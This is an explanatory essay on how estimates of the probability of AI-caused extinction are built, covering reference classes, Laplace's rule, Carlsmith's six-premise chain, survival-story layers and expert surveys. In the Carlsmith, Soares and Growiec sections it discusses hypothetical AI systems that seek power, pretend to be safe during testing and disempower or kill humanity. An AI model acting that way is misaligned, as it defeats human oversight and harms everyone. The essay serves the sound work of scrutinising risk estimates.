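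Anyone who uses the 0.1% figure to argue that AI is safe tacitly assumes that AI adds nothing to the risk. The paper states that its limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and that it offers no guarantee about dangers our ancestors didn't face. The figure does show that if the chance of extinction this century is as high as 10%, nearly all of it must come from something new.

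**New technologies.** Most inventions, such as the refrigerator and the zipper, could never have killed everyone, so including them makes AI look safe for no good reason. If the class contains only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of extinction from the next such technology. But with only two cases, that figure comes mainly from the rule's starting assumption, which gives 50% when there are no cases at all. It is also too early to count either technology as safe, because both could still cause extinction.

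**Displaced species.** People who worry about AI often compare humanity's position to that of animals after humans arrived. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* provides the count of lost vertebrates and gives a normal background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 0.02%. Losing 1.8% of species in a little over a century is far above that rate, but the great majority survived.

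Humans aren't typical vertebrates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a large population, a wide range and a varied diet all protect a species, and *Extinction of the human species* adds that a catastrophe would have to reach people in almost every environment on Earth and defeat their attempts to respond. These are reasons to go below 1.8%. But Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* were much more like us than most vertebrates are, and all three are extinct. Counting all three as victims of our species gives the 80%, although the evidence supports only the weaker claim that our ancestors probably drove *some* other human species to extinction. Both rows also assume that a more capable competitor already exists, so neither estimates the chance that someone will build one.

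**Failed prophecies.** Andreessen puts AI doom in this class when he compares the fear of it to the Salem witch trials. Every past prophecy of human extinction has failed, but that would be true whatever the real risk had been, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Using this class also assumes that today's warnings have the same sort of origin as the old ones. Hubinger's warning could instead belong with engineers' warnings about their own employers' products. In January 1986, the day before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned against launching it in cold weather.

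### What counts as one trial

The rows for inventions treat AI as a single trial, but each new AI model could just as well count as a trial. If developers have released 100 models without ending the world, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of ending it. If the rule is updated after each safe release, it gives about a 50% chance that one of the next 100 models ends the world.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem using two imaginary seismologists, Ada and Byron, who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. Ada counts the decade as one trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. Byron counts each year as a trial and gets 10/21, or 48%. They have the same data, but the rule gives them different priors. Before the observations began, Ada would have put the chance of an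 earthquake within a decade at 50%, and Byron would have put it at 91%.

Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to let the length of a trial shrink toward zero. If nothing has happened in T years, then

chance of at least one event in the next t years = t / (T + t)

The answer no longer depends on whether someone counts in days or decades. It does depend on when they start counting. Here is the chance of AI extinction in the next ten years under three starting points:

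| Start of the record | Years without extinction | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 71% |
| Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, 1956 | 70 | 12.5% |
| First modern humans | 200,000 | 0.005% |

The table's only evidence is that everyone is still alive. I doubt even Yudkowsky would defend the 71% on these grounds, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula works badly on short records when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, says Laplace's rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a starting probability of 50%. Another comment there points to an error in the opposite direction, since the rule doesn't account for improving technology, which makes advanced AI more likely over time.

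### Is any past case similar enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that induction, or inference from past cases, can't provide a probability of AI extinction. A base rate is only as good as the resemblance between the causes of the past cases and the possible causes of the event. That resemblance is nearly perfect for coin tosses and good for car accidents, but similar cases are harder to find for political events. No country had left the eurozone when people were forecasting a Greek exit in 2015, but Tetlock argues that forecasters could still have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

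AI extinction, in their view, is far more unusual than any of these. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these tells us anything about whether someone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that those are the main uncertainties. (They go on to argue that governments shouldn't base policy on the resulting figures.)

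Their claim that AI extinction has "no reference class" is too strong, and they soften it themselves by calling the difference one of degree. The fate of displaced species has some bearing on what might happen *after* people lose control of a more capable AI. But they are right that the difference is large. Car insurers who choose different data might disagree by 20%, while the classes above range from 0.1% to 80%.

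### How astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids

In all of recorded history, nobody has seen an asteroid a kilometer wide hit the Earth. Astronomers can still say how often it happens. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, started with the asteroids that telescopes had found near the Earth's orbit and corrected for the ones that telescopes tend to miss. They estimated that there are about 830 at least a kilometer wide. Simulated orbits give each of these roughly a 0.2% chance of hitting the Earth in a million years, so

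830 × 0.002 ≈ 1.7 impacts per million years

or one about every 600,000 years. The chance in any given century is about 1 in 6,000. For asteroids over 5 kilometers wide, which are likelier to threaten human survival, it is about 3 in a million.

Observations can show that a model like this is wrong. This one implies that a 10-meter asteroid reaches Earth about every 40 years, but records of fireballs suggest one every 10 years. Nesvorný and colleagues call the mismatch a problem and suspect that they have misjudged how much light the smallest asteroids reflect.

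Different methods of estimating how often asteroids hit the Earth also give broadly similar answers. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of the paths of five million asteroids over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which works out to an impact by an asteroid over 140 meters wide about every 11,000 years. Nesvorný and colleagues put the interval at 19,000 to 24,000 years. Nugent and colleagues say that such estimates have been "roughly constant" for 80 years, although the ones they list differ by up to a factor of 50. LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates of p(doom) differ far more, by a factor of about 10,000.

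A large dataset isn't enough without a known mechanism. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal starts from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a neat mathematical curve, and extends the curve to the whole human population. The result is a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data span about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the line on the graph bent downward very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times smaller. Astronomers extrapolate too, but they know what makes an asteroid hit a planet, and large asteroids obey the same laws of motion as small ones.

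Even for asteroids, researchers can reliably estimate only the chance of an impact. The chance of extinction also depends on how people respond, and titotal points out that nobody can reliably estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect a large asteroid. With AI, human decisions affect every stage, from whether anyone builds a dangerous system to whether anyone can stop it. Researchers have no equivalent for AI of the 830 asteroids or the 0.2%.

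### Forecasting without a good class

Hájek's argument applies to every forecast of a single event, so it can't discredit p(doom) without discrediting the others too. A superforecaster who gives a ceasefire a 17% chance also has to decide which earlier wars to compare with this one, though someone who keeps choosing bad comparisons for ceasefires will get bad scores. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once lessens the problem, and that statistical tools can minimize it across the whole set but can't solve it for an individual case. AI extinction is an individual case, so by that argument the tools can't solve the problem for p(doom).

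A forecaster who can't choose between classes can blend them. If she treats the figures as chances for this century and gives equal weight to human survival (0.1%), inventions (1%), vertebrates (1.8%) and prophecies (0.5%), the average is 0.85%. If she replaces the vertebrates with the three lost human species (80%), the average rises to 20%. But the geometric mean of that second set, which is the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together, is only 1.4%. Blending stops her from relying on a single comparison and makes her write down her weights. But the weights and the method of averaging are judgments too, and she can't use past data to check whether she got them right.

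The lack of a fitting class doesn't mean that the risk is small. Nuclear war has never caused human extinction either, but John F. Kennedy put the odds of a nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on all natural risks combined.

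Ignorance isn't a reason to give a high probability either. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%, so his answer is roughly 700 times too high. Ed can correct himself by looking up the geology, but a person who reaches 5% for AI extinction in the same way has nothing similar to look up.

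## Building the number from a chain of steps

People who estimate the risk from AI can also break the event into parts, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts. They describe a route to disaster as a series of steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Nobody disputes this rule, which holds for any three events. The arguments are about which steps to include and what numbers to give them.

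### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that can plan, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Power helps with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals might try to take it.

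Carlsmith estimated the chance that this leads by 2070 to an existential catastrophe, which wouldn't have to kill anyone.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
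| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise is his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. He gave the second premise 80% because planning seems useful for so many tasks, and left 20% for the possibility that collections of specialized systems can do the same work.

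He had the most trouble with the third premise. Developers train AI by rewarding behavior they can measure, and they don't directly control the goals that result. But he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them, unless the systems were good at pretending to be safe.

A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thought smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to react, but he doubted that every developer would be careful or that governments would coordinate well. He saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%. He admitted that he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

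In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. The updated report has no new figures for the six premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 57% would have produced the increase, but so would many other changes. Anyone who now considers the first premise settled can replace his 65% with 100%, which raises the original product from 5.1% to 7.9%.

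### Small differences at every step

If one person gives each of six steps a probability of 70%, a second gives each 80% and a third gives each 90%, multiplying the steps produces totals of 12%, 26% and 53%, though the three may feel that they broadly agree.

A long chain can therefore turn moderate disagreements about each step into a large disagreement about the final probability. LeCun's 0.01% and the bottom of Hinton's range, 10%, differ by a factor of 1,000. Neither man used a chain of six equally likely steps, but if they had, LeCun would have needed to give each step a probability of about 22%, and Hinton about 68%. Yudkowsky's 99.5% would require more than 99.9% at every step, and hardly anyone is that sure of six separate claims about the future. People with very high estimates usually reject the idea that disaster needs a long chain of events.

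Carlsmith tested his chain with low and high values that he found plausible for each premise. The result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had been considering.

### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith's premises describe what would have to go wrong. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from what could go right. They describe four ways in which humanity might escape:

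- **Technical plateau:** Scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** People can reliably detect and disable any AI system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these layers is enough for humanity to survive, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The chance of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the previous layers have failed. Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The paper's results cover the next few thousand years, so they aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

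The philosophers illustrate the method with imaginary forecasters. The middle columns show the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
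| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine at each of the four layers, so their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of nine to the fourth power, or 6,561. The paper mistakenly calls this the ratio between their estimates of the chance of survival, which are 99.99% and 34%.

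Cappelen and colleagues hope their approach will shift the burden of proof. Skeptics often dismiss stories of AI disaster as speculative, but they have to believe at least one survival story, and those are speculative too. For example, a technical plateau would have to occur despite the huge amounts of money and talent devoted to AI progress. A ban would need the agreement of competitors who all stand to gain from breaking it. AI systems may pursue the same resources as people, and oversight has to become more reliable as they become more powerful.

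The philosophers conclude from these objections that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must also give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the total below 5%, which they consider a strong commitment.

It isn't very strong, since two layers with even odds give a 75% chance that at least one holds. A forecaster who gives each of the four layers a 53% chance of holding gets a p(doom) just under 5%. The objections are good reasons not to give every layer 90%, but the paper doesn't show that 53% or 60% would be unreasonable. Its long time frame makes optimism harder, because a scientific obstacle that lasts until 2070 might not last for a thousand years.

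### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Someone who gives a step a 50% probability may think that it is either very likely or very unlikely, and not know which. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates studied how much this kind of doubt matters. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI disempowering nearly everyone once it had the power to do a lot of damage, to 97%, for strong incentives to build AGI. The product of the six averages was 18.7%. When he asked directly for the probability of catastrophe, the average answer was 23.2%.

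He then had a computer pick one person's answer to the first question at random, another answer to the second question, and so on, and multiply the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. His main estimate, the geometric mean, was 1.6%.

The results are mostly low because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave that product unchanged.

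A smaller example shows why the choice of average matters. Suppose disaster takes two steps, and a forecaster thinks the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. There are three possible results:

| Probabilities of the two steps | Chance that this is the true situation | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both 90% | 25% | 81% |
| One 90%, one 10% | 50% | 9% |
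| Both 10% | 25% | 1% |

The median risk is 9%, but the probability of disaster is the mean, 25%. In 400 worlds divided in these proportions, about 81 of the 100 most dangerous would end in disaster, along with 18 of the 200 in the middle and 1 of the 100 safest. That makes 100 out of 400, or 25%. The forecaster would have got the same answer by calling each step 50% and multiplying, so her uncertainty about the steps lowers the median without changing the mean.

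Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which in this example gives 12.5%, half the true probability. In his simulations the gap was wider. Their ordinary mean was about 9.6%, six times his headline figure. (The 18.7% was higher still mainly because he had averaged the answers to each question by their odds too, which gives extra weight to answers near 100%.)

Bates treated each simulated result as a world that we might be living in. If so, his geometric average of 1.6% can't be the overall chance of catastrophe, because the most dangerous 5% of worlds, where the risk is at least 50%, alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. Geometric averages are easier to defend for a different task, combining several people's forecasts of the same event. Bates conceded that people could argue about whether 1.6% gave fair odds for a bet, and he cared more about the spread of results. His finding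 that most combinations of answers imply a low risk, and a few a very high one, doesn't depend on which average he chose.

The result does depend on mixing answers from different people. Suppose the 10% and 90% in the small example came from an optimist who said 10% to both questions and a pessimist who said 90% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers adds imaginary people who are optimistic about one step and pessimistic about the other, which lowers the mean to 25%.

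Bates acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle" if answers to different questions were related. When he multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to about 17%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

### Too many steps or too few

A chain gives too low a number if the catastrophe could happen without some of its steps. Carlsmith's second premise requires strong incentives, but he noted that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Someone might also accidentally release a system that didn't look attractive to use. He therefore treated his 5% as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

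The number will also be too low if the forecaster doesn't fully account for the earlier steps when estimating the later ones. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance, but the second has a 90% chance if the first happens. The chance of both is 45%, not 25%. In Carlsmith's chain, anyone estimating the fifth premise has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. People in that world are probably worse at controlling AI than we would have guessed, which makes the next failure more likely.

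Adding steps can lower the final estimate even when every step is necessary, because people hesitate to give probabilities near 100%. A cautious person who assigns 50% to every step gets 12.5% with three steps and 0.1% with ten. If the questions instead list ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive, answering 50% to each gives a 99.9% chance of doom.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, but he pointed out that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

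Leaving out a necessary step causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Carlsmith warned that an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many separate things have to happen. Quoting his 5.1% as the chance of extinction skips the step from humans losing power to humans dying. If that step has a probability of one half, as Christiano's estimates for AI takeover and the deaths of most humans imply, the 5.1% falls to about 2.6%.

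People can also leave out the first step by giving a conditional p(doom) when asked for an overall one. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) write the conditional figure as p(doom|TAI), where TAI is transformative AI, meaning machines that can do every economically valuable task better than humans.

Growiec and Prettner compare whole futures instead of assigning a probability to each link in one chain. In the best, which they call "cornucopia", AI with goals that fit human flourishing runs a fully automated, fast-growing economy. In another, AI with the wrong goals kills everyone soon after taking over. In a third, humans survive the takeover but die out later, perhaps because the AI gains a new ability or because a risk that built up unnoticed causes a disaster. A forecast of extinction by 2070 would not include this third future if AI took over in 2060 and people died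 out in 2090.

The economists expect AI to take over most important decisions once it outperforms humans, since firms that keep slower human decision-makers will lose to firms that don't. The outcome in their scenarios therefore depends mostly on the AI's goals. In Carlsmith's chain, humans probably keep their power, but if AI takes it from them against their will, the result is almost certainly a catastrophe. So we can't simply use one model's probability of "AI takeover" in the other.

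Each of these models also leaves out whole routes to disaster. Growiec and Prettner don't count accidents or deliberate misuse by people, and they say that the total risk is therefore higher than their analysis assumes. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls Carlsmith's model conjunctive, because all six conditions must hold. It contrasts this with a disjunctive model by Nate Soares, in which any one of several conditions can cause a catastrophe. If the routes are independent and have risks r₁, r₂ and so on, then

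total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

Five independent routes to extinction with a 5% risk each give a total risk of 23%. If the routes share causes, such as careless developers, the true total is lower, so assuming independence makes the estimate too high. For related steps in a chain, the same assumption usually makes the estimate too low.

### What the chain reveals about a disagreement

Soares gave his own figures for Carlsmith's three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).

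| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous ones disempower humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| All three | About 5% | 77% |

Soares thought even 77% was a little low, partly because he saw other routes to catastrophe. His total is 17 times Carlsmith's, but they nearly agree on the first premise and disagree most on the last. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's 20% for the last premise and kept his other answers, his total would fall from 77% to 16%.

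Their written exchange shows that the gap comes from a disagreement about how suddenly an AI system could become able to wipe out humanity. They couldn't have learned this by comparing only their estimates of 5% and 77%. Soares expects the ability to arrive quite suddenly, for example when a system designs tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood. He argues that a system that gets 90% of the way to such a design doesn't get 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replies that the first airplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved gradually. If dangerous abilities also develop gradually, there may be time for early accidents to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements.

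They still couldn't look up the right probability for the last premise. Astronomers got the figures for their asteroid calculation from telescopes and simulated orbits, but Carlsmith chose his by weighing arguments, and he said he hadn't defined the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. Researchers may be able to test some of the six steps separately, but until they do, the probabilities of the steps are uncalibrated guesses, just as a single estimate of p(doom) would be.

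Someone who is generally too worried about AI will probably guess too high at most steps, and someone who is too relaxed will probably guess too low. The errors in those guesses are therefore less likely to cancel out than if they were unrelated. Overstating each of six probabilities by a fifth makes their product about three times too high.

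## How surveys obtain the numbers, and how wording changes them

Carlsmith chose the probabilities for his six premises by himself, whereas a survey can collect the judgments of thousands of people. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. None of the questions was about extinction alone, and the answers depended on the wording, although people often summarize the result by saying that the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of human extinction.

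### Four questions about the worst outcomes

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 editions of the AI Impacts survey. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, about 20,000 people. It offered them $50 each, and 2,778 took part.

Everyone was asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got one of three other questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

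| Respondents gave the chance that | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, but the last row is an exception. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet its median estimate is twice as high, as it was in 2022. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. It probably happens here because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

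The doubling of the median makes the inconsistency look larger than it was. The share of people who gave at least 10% was 51% instead of 47%. That small difference moved the median from 5% to 10% because people favor round numbers such as these.

Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when AI will overtake people. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 when the question was about all *tasks*, but not until 2116 when it was about all *occupations*, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The form of the question also mattered. Some people named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks, and their answers averaged 17 years away, while others gave probabilities for preset years, and their answers implied 34 years.

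Because of the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, as the survey's leader, Katja Grace, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, since several respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. People also tend to omit the phrase when they quote the survey. For example, Grey and Segerie report the mean answer to the 100-year question, 14.4%, as researchers' estimate of "extinction risk".

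### The 85% who didn't take part

Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey, so nonresponse could in principle bias the results by almost any amount. Of those who answered the question about AI advances that set no deadline, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower probability, the true share among all those contacted would be 7%.

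Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers suspected the survey had an alarmist slant. They pointed to the framing of the questions and to funding from organizations that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI.

AI Impacts replies that its invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It adds that about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction, and their median estimate was also 5%.

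Researchers most interested in the subject may still have replied more often, which would make the results somewhat too high. People who had thought more about the subject gave slightly higher answers, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried. If researchers who would say at least 10% were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, their true share would be 31% instead of 47%. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, thinks even a twofold effect would be surprisingly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. Non-response could therefore change the figures noticeably, but it probably isn't the only reason they are high.

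A team at University College London drew the opposite conclusion from a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "Our survey suggests not". According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people that team contacted responded.

The two surveys may not contradict each other. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. When the survey's eleven scenarios are ranked by how many respondents found them extremely concerning, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals comes seventh. A researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about deepfakes, which are much more likely to affect her.

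### Why the mean is three times the median

The 1,321 people who estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Ten invented answers produce almost the same pair of figures:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. The two highest answers make up nearly three quarters of the sum of all the answers. If the person who said 80% had said 40%, the mean would drop to 12.4% and the median would still be 5%. No low answer can offset an answer of 80%, because a probability can't be below zero.

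The median describes a typical researcher, since half of the respondents gave a higher number and half a lower one. The mean suits someone who wants a single probability and thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because it gives every answer equal weight.

Some forecasters instead combine answers with the geometric mean of the odds, which has the advantage of giving the same result whether they average the answers before or after updating on the same evidence. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities does not. Suppose one person says 1% and another says 50%, so that their mean is 25.5%. If both then learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, they move to 2.9% and 75%, and their new mean is 39%. Applying the same evidence directly to the 25.5% gives 51%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the combined probability goes from 9% to 23% in either order.

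This average is extremely sensitive to tiny answers. The 0% in the list of ten makes the result 0%. If that person had said 1 in 1,000, the result would be 5.5%, compared with 2.8% for 1 in a million and 0.7% for 1 in a trillion. The ordinary mean would stay at about 16.4% in all these cases. Few people could explain why they chose 1 in a trillion over 1 in a million, so it's odd to let that choice cut the group's estimate by three quarters.

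The median can hide a change of opinion. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If enough people choose 5%, the median stays there while the answers on either side move.

### What people mean by 1%, 5% and 10%

Round answers suggest that people are picking one of a few levels of concern instead of calculating a probability. Someone who says 5% may mean only that extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about, and might just as readily have said 3% or 8%.

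Rounding to whole percentages distorts small risks more. On average, an asteroid at least a kilometer wide hits the Earth in about one century out of 6,000. Someone who thinks the chance of AI extinction this century is ten times that average rate should answer 0.17%. If she sticks to whole numbers, she has to choose between 0% and 1%, which is about six times her estimate.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that researchers who say 5% really mean something like 0.0001%, since a person rounding 0.0001% to a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. She suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them wouldn't change the median. This is a good reply to the worry about rounding, but it doesn't help if the way a survey asks for a number changes how likely people think extinction is.

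### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside the XPT, its 2022 forecasting tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample examples of improbable events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction from all causes fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

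The lower figure isn't obviously better. It implies that human extinction is 50 times less likely than a given person being killed by lightning, which seems very low for a question that covered nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so nobody knows which lowered the answers. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the format, because people usually see odds such as 1 in a million for lotteries and percentages for things like elections. Another blamed the examples and suggested an experiment to settle it, in which some people would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and others would see ordinary events written as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

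It is also unclear how much the effect applies to experts. An FRI employee, giving a personal view in the same discussion, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be weaker among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be very large. If the "1 in X" format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, an estimate of 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

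The employee added that FRI had begun a project on forecasting low probabilities. A year later, Karger admitted to Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to elicit such forecasts.

AI Impacts is cautious about the finding because researchers have seen it only once. Grace also argues that people who think hard about AI risk must come across other improbable events, so if such comparisons reliably lowered estimates, theirs would be low. In her survey, their estimates are similar to other people's or somewhat higher. This argument is weak because people who already believe a risk is high are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

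A fixed list of answers can distort the results too. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. They adapted AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". They also had people choose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", instead of giving any number they liked. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% range.

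Kestin and Soares attribute the gap between this figure and the researchers' 5% partly to the audience, who had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and partly to the changes in the question. To calculate averages, they treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the reported mean would have been 2.5% even if everyone in the room had thought the risk was zero.

### How far apart the answers are

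XPT participants had background information, months to think and people to argue with, but their answers were still very far apart. Most of the difference is hard to see on an ordinary chart. On a scale from 0% to 100%, 1% and 0.0001% look almost identical, although one is 10,000 times the other. A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same amount of space.

The superforecasters' highest estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest, leaving out answers of exactly zero, which can't be placed on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, most of the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, with two far below the rest. For both groups combined, leaving out seven answers of zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about 1 in a million to 37%, a difference of a factor of about 400,000. The group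 medians, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, differ by a factor of only eight, so comparing medians misses most of the disagreement.

AI experts' answers varied even more for extinction by 2030, spanning about ten orders of magnitude. Most people want to give smaller probabilities for nearer deadlines, and few have practice choosing between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

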